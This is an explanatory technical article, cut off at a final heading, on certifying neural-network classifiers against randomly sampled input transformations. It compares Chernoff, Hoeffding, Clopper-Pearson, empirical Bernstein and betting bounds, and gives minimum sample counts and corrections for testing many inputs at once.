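# Certifying Classifiers Against Randomly Sampled Transformations with Chernoff-Type Bounds

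## What does it mean to certify a classifier against random transformations?

Probabilistic certification uses a finite number of tests to bound how often random changes to an input make a classifier give a wrong label. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after an everyday change, such as a slight rotation, shift, blur or overexposure, though a person would have no trouble with it. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, give the example of a car camera that shakes on a bumpy road. An engineer can test for this by rotating a picture at random a thousand times and counting the mistakes. A certificate adds a guarantee, such as "with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.1% of these rotations lead to a wrong label".

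The guarantees come from concentration inequalities, mainly Chernoff bounds, which limit how likely a random quantity is to be far from its mean. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) applied a Chernoff bound to a classifier's output probabilities, whereas earlier work had applied one to a count of its mistakes. The title abbreviates the method's name, Chernoff-Cramér Certification.

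### The failure probability of one photograph

A classifier is a function that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each of $K$ labels. Its prediction $h(x)$ is the label with the largest probability. A transformation $T_\theta$ alters $x$ in a way determined by the parameter $\theta$, which is drawn at random from a distribution. In the running example, $x$ is a photograph, $\theta$ is an angle, and $T_\theta(x)$ is the photograph rotated by $\theta$ degrees, after the software has interpolated between pixels and filled the empty corners. Every angle between −10 and +10 degrees is equally likely. Pautov and colleagues used this range for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

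The failure probability is the chance that a randomly drawn angle produces a wrong label:

$$p = \Pr_{\theta}\big[\,h(T_\theta(x)) \neq c\,\big],$$

where $c$ is the correct label. With uniform angles, $p$ is just the total width of the failing angles divided by 20 degrees. Probabilistic robustness at tolerance $\varepsilon$ means that $p \le \varepsilon$. Worst-case robustness, which much of the literature calls adversarial or deterministic robustness, means that $h(T_\theta(x)) = c$ for every allowed angle without exception.

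Suppose the classifier mislabels the photograph only when the angle lies between 7.00 and 7.01 degrees. The window is 0.01 degrees wide, so $p = 0.01/20 = 0.0005$. The classifier is probabilistically robust at tolerance 0.001, but not at 0.0001. It is not worst-case robust, since anyone who knows about the window can turn the photograph by 7.005 degrees and fool it every time.

Worst-case robustness implies $p = 0$. Zhang and colleagues call the two properties "equivalent" at tolerance zero, which is true except when the classifier fails only on a set of angles with zero width. If the class probabilities vary continuously with the angle, a wrong label that wins outright at one angle also wins at nearby angles, so the failure has some width and $p$ is positive. If rounding or a jump in the software breaks this continuity, the classifier can fail at a single isolated angle while $p$ is zero.

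Definitions also differ on what counts as a failure. Some authors compare the classifier's label for the transformed image with the true label, while others compare it with the classifier's label for the original image. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier labels the original image correctly.

Whether a small $p$ is good enough depends on how the angle is chosen. A shaking camera does not select for angles where the classifier fails, so the engineer needs to know how often those angles will occur. An adversary would look for them, and *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) raises the objection that the existence of a failing input might therefore be all that matters.

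### Tolerance and error level

Nobody can compute $p$ directly for a large neural network, so a certifier has to estimate it from sampled angles, and the estimate can be wrong. In the example, the probability that 1,000 random angles all miss the 0.01-degree failure window is $0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.61$. With 10,000 angles, it falls to about 0.7%.

For this reason a sampled certificate contains two probabilities, and they concern different random events. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is about transformations: it caps the share of angles that may fail. The error level $\alpha$ is about the certifier's own sample: it caps the chance that an unlucky draw of angles leads to a false certificate. Written out, the certifier draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, computes from them an upper bound $U$ with

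$$\Pr_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n}\big[\,U < p\,\big] \le \alpha,$$

and issues the certificate if $U \le \varepsilon$. In "with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.1% of rotations fail", both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ happen to be 0.001, which makes them easy to confuse. A certifier could just as well choose $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and would then be almost certain of a rather weak property.

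Some guarantees have only one of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction of a classifier that votes over noisy copies of its input. This is a worst-case property, so it has no $\varepsilon$, but they establish it by sampling and accept an $\alpha$ of 0.001. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, call this kind of method "probabilistic verification", where "probabilistic" refers only to $\alpha$. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, bound the probability that random noise changes a label by calculating with the network's weights. They draw no samples, so their guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ but no $\alpha$. They still use "confidence" to describe the tolerance $\varepsilon$, saying that a result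 that holds for 99.99% of the noise has a "confidence level" of 99.99%. Pautov and colleagues likewise label a tolerance of $10^{-10}$ "high confidence in certification".

A related slip concerns $p$ itself. Zhang and colleagues define a network as probabilistically robust if

$$\Pr\big[\,p < \tau\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

with $\tau$ as the tolerance and the outer probability taken over transformed images. But $p$ is already an average over the transformed images. It is a single number, 0.0005 in the example, and the statement $0.0005 < 0.001$ is simply true. Its probability is 1, just as the probability of $0.0005 < 0.0001$ is 0, and no choice of $\delta$ between 0 and 1 changes either. The outer probability only acquires a meaning if something inside it depends on the sample. The theorem on which their method rests does have that form: it limits the chance that an estimate computed from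 sampled transformations lies far from the true value. So the trouble is in the definition and the method survives it. Cohen and colleagues draw the line cleanly in an appendix, where the class probabilities are "fixed but unknown" and the counts are random.

Once the certifier has drawn the sample, a certificate is therefore either true or false. The 99.9% describes the procedure, which would certify a photograph that does not deserve it in at most one run out of a thousand.

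The notation does not help a reader who moves between papers. Baluta and colleagues even use $\theta$ for the tolerance.

| Work | Tolerance | Error level |
|---|---|---|
| Baluta and colleagues | $\theta$, with a further margin $\eta$ | $\delta$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\tau$ | $\delta$ |
| Pautov and colleagues | $\varepsilon$ | no letter; below $(1/2)^k$ for $k$ batches, under the theorem's conditions |
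| Cohen and colleagues | none (worst-case property) | $\alpha$ |
| Weng and colleagues | $1 - \gamma_L$ | none (no sampling) |

### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds for one input, one model and one distribution. The certificate for the photograph does not extend to another photograph, even of the same object. Retraining the network voids it, and changing the interpolation routine may too, because that routine is part of $T_\theta$. The distribution matters just as much. If a camera mount sags so that the angle is uniform between 6.9 and 7.1 degrees, the same 0.01-degree window gives $p = 0.05$, a hundred times the old value, even though the classifier is unchanged and every angle is within the original range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that all earlier work on the subject assumes a known and fixed distribution,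 which practitioners rarely have.

To describe a model over many inputs, Pautov and colleagues report its probabilistically certified accuracy, or PCA. For a test set of $m$ images,

$$\mathrm{PCA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } h(x) = c \text{ and } U(x) < \varepsilon}{m}.$$

An image counts toward the PCA only if the classifier labels the original correctly and certification succeeds at tolerance $\varepsilon$. This differs from averaging the failure probabilities. If every image in a test set has $p = 0.01$, the classifier withstands 99% of random transformations on average, but its PCA at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ should be close to zero. If 99% of the images never fail and the rest always do, the average is again 99%, but the PCA can be as high as 99%. Zhao's (2025) guide to the field, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists the average as a separate measure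 called "total statistical robustness".

Each certificate counted in the PCA may be false with probability up to $\alpha$, and these errors accumulate. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for the equivalent figure in their own setting. It also applies to PCA, because their argument requires only independent sampling for each image and a probability of at most $\alpha$ that an image is wrongly certified. With 500 images, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 99.9% confidence in the overall figure, the correction lowers a measured PCA of 60% to a guaranteed 59%. If the PCA is meant to describe photographs in general, testing only 500 images adds a larger uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

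Pautov and colleagues do not add up the error levels over the images. For a network under changes of brightness, they state that, with probability at least $1 - (1/2)^{30}$, almost 60% of the images each keep their correct label with probability above $1 - 10^{-7}$. The $(1/2)^{30}$, roughly $10^{-9}$, is the error level for a single image. The sum over their 500 test images is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is the error level for the joint statement. The difference hardly matters in practice at numbers this small, provided that the theorem behind the $(1/2)^{30}$ applies.

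### Where the idea came from

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed measuring robustness by the probability of failure. Formal verification at the time checked whether any counterexample existed. They objected that finding one doesn't show how robust the network is, and that proving there are none takes too much computation for networks of useful size. In their example, a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle will almost certainly have some failures and will probably be too large to verify, but the manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it. Since most applications have some acceptable level of risk, they argued, it is enough to show that the probability of a violation lies below a threshold. They estimated $p$ with a simulation method for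 rare events. Cohen and colleagues declined to use this method because it seemed to lack a formal high-probability guarantee, meaning an $\alpha$ in the terms used here.

Weng and colleagues published their sample-free bounds at about the same time, intending them for noise from data quantization, preprocessing and the environment. Baluta and colleagues then certified large networks with an explicit error level, assuming only that one can draw independent samples and run the network on them. All this work concerned small random changes to individual pixels. Pautov and colleagues in 2021 and Zhang and colleagues in 2022 introduced rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, which are still studied less often than pixel noise. Of the fifteen entries in Zhao's chronological table, twelve deal with pixel noise and only these two with such transformations.

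In 2026, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* adopted this definition as a quantity to maximise during training, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applied it to medical images.

### Two uses of Chernoff bounds

In the same table, Zhao lists "Chernoff bounds" for Baluta and colleagues and the "Cramer-Chernoff inequality" for Pautov and colleagues, each next to "simple Monte Carlo". The two methods apply the inequality to different random quantities and obtain different results from it, although their entries look nearly identical.

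The inequality itself is short. For any random quantity $X$, any level $a$ and any $t > 0$,

$$\Pr[X \ge a] = \Pr\big[e^{tX} \ge e^{ta}\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tX}\big]}{e^{ta}}.$$

The equality holds because the exponential function is increasing. The last step uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level by its mean divided by that level. The expectation on the right, as a function of $t$, is the moment generating function of $X$. Every $t$ gives a valid bound, so we choose the one that makes the bound smallest.

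Baluta and colleagues take $X$ to be the number of failures among $n$ sampled inputs. Each test result is 0 or 1, so the moment generating function depends only on $n$ and $p$, and the inequality becomes an explicit formula. A certifier needs to guard against a count that is too low. In the form they use, the share of failures in the sample falls below $p$ by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\eta^2/(2p)}$. This probability is over the certifier's random sample, and the formula controls $\alpha$.

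Pautov and colleagues take the discrepancy $Z$ instead, the largest change in any class probability that a random transformation causes. They compare it with the margin $d$, half the gap between the two largest class probabilities on the original image. If the classifier gives the photograph 0.80 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", then $d = 0.35$. A rotation that moves every class probability by less than 0.35 leaves "cat" above 0.45 and everything else below it, so the label stands. For a correctly labelled photograph it follows that

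$$p \le \Pr[Z \ge d] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}}.$$

The randomness now comes from a single transformation, and the inequality bounds $p$ directly, so the bound can be compared with $\varepsilon$. The inequality does not control $\alpha$. The distribution of $Z$ is unknown, so the expectation has to be estimated with a sample average. That average may be too low, and a separate argument has to limit the probability of this. Zhang and colleagues use the same margin but record only whether $Z$ stayed below $d$, so theirs is a counting method.

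$Z$ keeps information that a count of successes discards. A rotation that barely moves the class probabilities and one that almost changes the label both count as successes, but they give different values of $Z$. Pautov and colleagues report certificates at tolerances down to $10^{-10}$ with the settings they give for their experiments, 30 batches of 200 transformed copies. A count of 6,000 copies with no failures supports a tolerance of only about 0.001 at 99.9% confidence.

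## How does a count of failures among samples become a guarantee?

Suppose that 1,000 random rotations of the photograph produce no wrong label. The failure probability $p$ could still be positive. A value of 5% is implausible, since 1,000 correct labels in a row would then have a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. With the earlier example's 0.05%, the probability was 61%, so the result does not count against that value. An upper confidence bound lies between these two values, at the largest $p$ for which a result this good still has a probability of at least $\alpha$. The inequalities below differ in how tightly they bound that probability.

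The bounds require the certifier to fix the number of samples $N$ in advance, draw the angles independently from the stated distribution, and test a network that does not depend on those draws. Each rotation then fails independently with probability $p$, so the number of failures $S$ follows the binomial distribution. The last condition is easy to break. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, says that the learner must commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. If an engineer retrains the network on the angles that failed and then counts failures on the same angles, the count is no longer binomial. It is also not binomial if the engineer keeps sampling rotations until the count looks good, which calls for bounds that hold at a random stopping time.

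### The Chernoff bound for a count

Let $s$ be the number of failures that the certifier observes. The quantity to bound is the probability of seeing $s$ failures or fewer. For any temperature $t > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[S \le s] = \Pr\big[e^{-tS} \ge e^{-ts}\big] \le e^{ts}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tS}\big] = e^{ts}\big(1 - p + p\,e^{-t}\big)^N.$$

The last step uses independence. $S$ is a sum of $N$ results, each 0 or 1, so $e^{-tS}$ is a product of $N$ independent factors, and its mean is the product of their means. Each factor equals $e^{-t}$ with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise.

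It remains to choose $t$. Write $\hat p = s/N$ for the observed share of failures, and suppose that $\hat p < p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{t} = p(1-\hat p)/\big(\hat p(1-p)\big)$, and substituting this value gives

$$\Pr[S \le s] \le e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}.$$

KL is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $\hat p = p$ and grows as $\hat p$ moves away from $p$. This proof is the usual textbook one, called the "moment method" in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018), which also gives four others.

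The certifier turns the inequality into a bound on $p$ by reporting $U$, the largest value of $p$ that satisfies $N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \le \ln(1/\alpha)$. For a fixed true $p$, the bound $U$ falls below $p$ only when the count is so low that $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|p)}$ is less than $\alpha$. These counts run from 0 up to some largest value $s^*$, and by the Chernoff bound at $s^*$, the probability of observing one of them is below $\alpha$.

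The exponential trick makes the Chernoff bound larger than the exact probability. If the true $p$ is 2.4%, the probability of at most 10 failures in 1,000 samples is 0.001, and the Chernoff bound on it is 0.0049, about five times too large. This gap matters less as $N$ grows. The probability of exactly $s$ failures is at least $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|p)}/(N+1)$, so the Chernoff bound is too large by a factor of at most $N+1$, while the probability itself shrinks exponentially in $N$. *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the binomial tail for finite samples, both in terms of the relative entropy. *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (Kuszmaul, 2025) derives Chernoff bounds with almost no algebra, along with lower bounds that match up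 to a constant factor in the exponent.

### Hoeffding's inequality as a weaker consequence

Nobody can solve $N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \ln(1/\alpha)$ for $p$ in closed form, though a computer does it instantly. Replacing the relative entropy with something simpler and smaller gives a formula that fits on one line. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \frac{p - \hat p}{p(1-p)} \ge 4(p - \hat p),$$

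because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4. Integrating from $\hat p$ to $p$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \ge 2(p-\hat p)^2$, and the Chernoff bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality, $\Pr[S \le s] \le e^{-2N(p-\hat p)^2}$. The corresponding upper bound on the failure probability is

$$U = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when $p$ is small because it replaces $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single result, with 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. The replacement is exact for a classifier that errs half the time, but at $p = 0.001$ the true variance is about 250 times smaller than 1/4. Certification is only interesting for classifiers with error rates this low.

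In Langford's example, using Hoeffding's inequality instead of an exact calculation does little harm. A rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the rule's error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, while an exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47.

For $\hat p < p$, the relative entropy is at least $(p-\hat p)^2/(2p)$, which gives an intermediate bound, the form of the Chernoff bound that Baluta and colleagues use. It keeps the dependence on $p$ and loosens $U$ by only a factor of two when there are no failures.

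### Clopper-Pearson: the exact calculation

A computer can also add up the binomial probabilities directly. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is

$$U = \max\Big\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j} \ge \alpha\Big\}.$$

Statistical software computes the exact binomial upper bound in one call, as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $N-s$. This bound, which Langford calls "essentially, perfectly tight", holds for the same reason as the Chernoff version but uses the exact tail probability.

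With no failures the sum has a single term, $(1-p)^N$. The Chernoff bound gives the same value: with $s = 0$ the expression $(1-p+pe^{-t})^N$ keeps falling as $t$ grows, and its limit is $(1-p)^N$. The two methods therefore coincide, at

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/N} \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

The common practice of reporting a mean plus or minus two standard deviations breaks down when the tests produce no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the interval has zero width no matter how few tests were run. Langford objects to the practice because a binomial count does not resemble a Gaussian when the error rate is close to zero, as it should be for a good classifier.

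### Results that are not simply right or wrong

Clopper-Pearson works only for results that are 0 or 1. Some quantities, such as the change in a class probability, take values in between. The relative-entropy bound and Hoeffding's inequality still hold for independent values between 0 and 1, but when the average is 0.5, they give the same margin of error as for fair coin tosses. That margin is far too wide if the values all lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

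A bound that uses the variance does better. Bennett's inequality states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the mean of a quantity $Y$ between 0 and 1 exceeds its sample average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{3N},$$

but the certifier does not know $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance $V_N$. They first show that the true standard deviation exceeds $\sqrt{V_N}$ by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/(N-1)}$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Using this alongside Bennett's inequality means that either statement could fail, so each gets an error level of $\alpha/2$. The result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

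$$U = \bar Y + \sqrt{\frac{2V_N\ln(2/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(N-1)}.$$

The 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about the variance. For the values between 0.48 and 0.52, with $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound lies at most 0.020 above the average, compared with 0.059 for Hoeffding's inequality. A count of failures does not benefit in this way. The variance of a 0/1 result follows from its mean, so estimating the variance separately loosens the bound without adding information to the count.

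Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test each candidate value $m$ of the mean with a game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$. Each observation $Y_i$ multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda_i(Y_i - m)$, where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing $Y_i$, within limits that keep the money from going negative. If $m$ is the true mean, every round is fair, so the expected final sum is one unit. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then ends with $1/\alpha$ units or more with probability at most $\alpha$. The certifier discards each $m$ whose gambler ends with at least $1/\alpha$ units and reports the largest remaining value as an upper bound on the mean.

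The Chernoff argument is a special case, because for 0/1 results $e^{-tY}/\mathbb{E}[e^{-tY}]$ is such a fair bet with a constant stake. For values in between, Hoeffding's version corresponds to a game tilted against the gambler, who therefore gets rich less often than the bound allows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this by making the game fair, and they let the stakes adapt to the variance observed so far. In their simulations, the resulting intervals are clearly narrower than those from Hoeffding's or the empirical Bernstein inequality, especially when the data have low variance and are skewed.

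A gambler who stakes the maximum allowed is betting that there will be no failures. After $N$ correct labels, the gambler's money has grown by a factor of $(1-m)^{-N}$, which reproduces the Clopper-Pearson value, but a single failure loses all of it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the stake at one half or three quarters of the maximum. A gambler who always stakes half the maximum loses half the money at each failure and can keep betting.

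### One sample, six bounds

The table gives the upper bound on $p$ after 1,000 rotations with zero failures and with ten, at $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Bound | No failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.69% | 2.40% |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 0.69% | 2.65% |
| Betting, constant half stake | 1.37% | 2.74% |
| Chernoff, form used by Baluta and colleagues | 1.38% | 3.05% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.78% | 4.00% |
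| Hoeffding | 5.88% | 6.88% |

All six statements are correct at 99.9% confidence, but some are more useful than others. At a tolerance of 1%, a run without failures is enough to certify the photograph with Clopper-Pearson or the relative entropy formula, but not with the other four. The gap widens at stricter tolerances. Certifying $\varepsilon = 0.001$ without any failures takes 6,905 samples with Clopper-Pearson, 17,737 with empirical Bernstein and about 3.5 million with Hoeffding, because Hoeffding's requirement grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the other two with $1/\varepsilon$.

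For plain counts, there is little reason to use anything but Clopper-Pearson. The ranking of the other bounds can change with the data. With no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound than empirical Bernstein up to $N = 93$, because the 7/3 term in empirical Bernstein is still large. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) finds both orders in practice. Kotte lets a language model abstain on doubtful answers and wants to guarantee that the average error of the rest is below a target. Many of the error scores are fractions. Over 716 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 at strict targets, empirical Bernstein 72 and a betting method 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding's inequality overtook empirical Bernstein because the errors of the remaining answers vary more, and the variance term no longer tightens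 the bound enough.

### Why no cleverer inequality can save samples

After a run without failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most $\varepsilon$ when $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \alpha$, that is, when

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A better inequality cannot lower this number, and neither can richer data from the same samples. To prove it, take any method that certifies a network which never fails, and whose certificates are false with probability at most $\alpha$ whatever the distribution of the results. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of results for the network that never fails. A result here may be the whole vector of class probabilities and not just the label. Now mix in a rare failure: with probability $\varepsilon'$, slightly larger than $\varepsilon$, the result is a wrong label, and otherwise it comes from $P_0$. All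 $N$ samples come from $P_0$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon')^N$. When that happens the method receives exactly the kind of data on which it issues certificates, so

$$\Pr[\text{certificate}] \ge (1-\varepsilon')^N.$$

But the failure probability is now $\varepsilon' > \varepsilon$ and the certificate is false, so the left side must be at most $\alpha$. Letting $\varepsilon'$ shrink towards $\varepsilon$ gives $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \alpha$, which is the condition that Clopper-Pearson requires.

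The proof assumes that the method always certifies a perfect network. A method that certifies a perfect network only half the time must satisfy $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le 2\alpha$, which lowers the minimum number of samples by about 10% at $\alpha = 0.001$.

Suppose one network gives the photograph a 0.95 probability of "cat" at every angle, and a second does the same except in a window 0.02 degrees wide, where it gives "dog" a probability close to 1. Unless a sampled angle falls in that window, the two networks return identical numbers. Seeing 0.95 a thousand times is therefore no evidence about untested angles unless we also know something else, such as how fast the output can change with the angle.

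The table lists the smallest $N$ at $\alpha = 0.001$, with the time it would take at 10,000 rotated copies per second.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Smallest $N$ | $N$ with Hoeffding | Time for smallest $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 688 | 34,539 | 0.07 seconds |
| $10^{-3}$ | 6,905 | 3.5 million | 0.7 seconds |
| $10^{-4}$ | 69,075 | 345 million | 7 seconds |
| $10^{-5}$ | 690,773 | $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 69 seconds |
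| $10^{-6}$ | 6.9 million | $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ | 12 minutes |
| $10^{-7}$ | 69 million | $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.9 hours |
| $10^{-8}$ | 691 million | $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 19 hours |
| $10^{-9}$ | 6.9 billion | $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 8 days |
| $10^{-10}$ | 69 billion | $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 80 days |

These times are for a single photograph. Lowering the error level $\alpha$ requires comparatively few extra samples, because the number of samples depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. Going from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ triples the number of samples.

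Any certificate that needs fewer samples than this must rest on an assumption. If the failure probability were $10^{-10}$, the 6,000 copies that Pautov and colleagues draw would contain no failures with probability 0.9999994. A guarantee at that tolerance therefore has to come from what they assume about the distribution of the discrepancy $Z$.

A prior belief about $p$ is an assumption too, though not always a strong one. Anderson and Sojoudi discuss a 2004 Bayesian method by Zakrzewski that treats all values of $p$ as equally likely before testing. After $N$ tests without a failure, the probability that $p$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ is then $(1-\varepsilon)^{N+1}$, so the prior has exactly the same effect as one more test without a failure.

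### A threshold that no network could reach

The limit is easy to overlook when planning an experiment. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested whether language models that extract the order of medical events from synthetic patient notes give the same answers when the text changes slightly. For each of 30 notes given to BioClinicalBERT, a model for clinical text, Andrew generated 100 variants with swapped abbreviations, synonyms, inserted words or character errors like those from scanning. Certifying a note required Clopper-Pearson bounds showing that at least 99% of such variants left the extracted relation unchanged and at least 99% left the supporting evidence unchanged. The overall error level was 0.01, split equally between the two bounds.

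No note earned a certificate, because 100 variants per note were too few. Even if all 100 succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is $0.005^{1/100} = 0.948$, below the required 0.99. Andrew points out that a certificate required at least 528 variants per note, the smallest $N$ for which $0.99^N \le 0.005$. The reported certification rate of zero therefore gives no information about the model's robustness. A second run, with a general language model, used 0.05 instead of 0.01 for both the tolerance and the error level. With those settings, 72 variants would have been enough, and 5 of 20 notes earned certificates when the model had to answer every time.

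The tolerance $\varepsilon$ made the certificate impossible. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the error level left at 0.005 for each bound, 104 variants would have been enough. Using one number for both the tolerance and the error level hides this, because tightening it looks like a single decision about rigour.

### Certifying hundreds of inputs at once

Andrew halved the error level because two bounds had to hold at once, and the same reasoning covers any number of certificates. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of $m$ events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If a certifier tests $m$ photographs at error level $\alpha/m$ each, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every certificate issued is true. Dividing the error level this way is called the Bonferroni correction.

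Without the correction, certifying 500 photographs at $\alpha = 0.001$ each can produce an expected 0.5 false certificates, and if the samples are independent, the chance of at least one can be as high as 39%. This worst case requires every photograph to have a failure probability just above the tolerance, which is unlikely, but the certifier cannot rule it out.

Dividing the error level $\alpha$ equally among $m$ photographs increases the required number of samples only logarithmically in $m$, since $\ln(1/\alpha)$ becomes $\ln(m/\alpha)$. Maurer and Pontil also state their bound in this form, for a finite collection of functions tested on the same data. For 500 photographs and a joint error level of 0.001, each photograph needs an error level of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the number of samples per photograph nearly doubles, from 6,905 to 13,116. If the budget stays at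 1,000 samples, the bound on the failure probability after a run without failures rises from 0.69% to 1.30%.

The union bound does not require the 500 tests to be independent, so the engineer can draw one list of angles and use it for every photograph. The correction by Cohen and colleagues, which needs separate draws, adjusts only the total and allows a few of the certificates to be false. Someone who wants to rely on the certificate for a particular photograph, picked after seeing all the results, should divide the error level among the 500 tests.

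### Fitting a safe region to the outputs

A count ignores how close the network came to failing. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, use the samples to locate the outputs. They call an output safe if a linear score of it is not negative. For a classifier the score can be the lead of the correct label over a rival, meaning the difference between the two outputs. The aim is to find a region that contains the network's output with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ and lies as far inside the safe side as possible:

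$$\text{maximise the lowest score in } R \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\text{output} \in R] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $R$ ranges over a family of simple shapes, such as balls. An optional penalty on the size of $R$ keeps the region tight around the outputs. A condition of this kind, which must hold only with a given probability, is a chance constraint, and in general it makes the problem intractable. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore use the scenario approach, a technique from control theory. They draw $N$ random inputs, run the network on them, and require $R$ to contain all $N$ outputs.

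A region that fits the sample need not contain 99.9% of future outputs, and the more freely its shape can vary, the greater the risk. If the optimisation problem is convex and $D$ numbers describe the shape, then

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + D\Big)$$

samples are enough for the region to satisfy the chance constraint with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A disc in the plane has $D = 3$, two coordinates for the centre and one for the radius. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ this comes to 581 samples.

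The simplest shape is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The solution is then the smallest score in the sample. If the correct label's lead never dropped below 10 in $N$ runs, the certifier states that it stays above 10 with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When the smallest lead is positive, this includes the zero-failure certificate and also gives a lower bound on the lead. With $D = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives 25,026 samples, which is more than necessary. The smallest of $N$ leads is too high only if all $N$ lie above the level that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs fails to exceed. This has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so 11,508 samples are enough.

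Anderson and Sojoudi tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, adding uniform random noise to every pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For a small network with two hidden layers, the closest misleading input lay at an average noise level of about 0.07. At a noise level of 0.1, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they still obtained a positive average lead of 10.25, while PROVEN, the sample-free method of Weng and colleagues, gave −42. At a noise level of 0.01, PROVEN's figure is higher, 24.5 against 14.1. These two numbers can hardly refer to the same digits and rivals, because the smallest lead in the samples barely changes between 101 and 25,026 draws, so the comparison deserves some caution.

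Each of these tests also considered only one rival label, picked at random. To cover all nine rivals, the published procedure divides both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ by nine and draws a separate sample for each rival, which multiplies the total number of samples by roughly 80 to 100. The engineer can avoid this by recording the lead over the strongest rival for every noisy input. Each input then gives a single number, as it did with one rival, so the minimum over the sample carries the same guarantee without dividing $\varepsilon$ or $\alpha$.

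## Can sampling stop as soon as the answer is clear?

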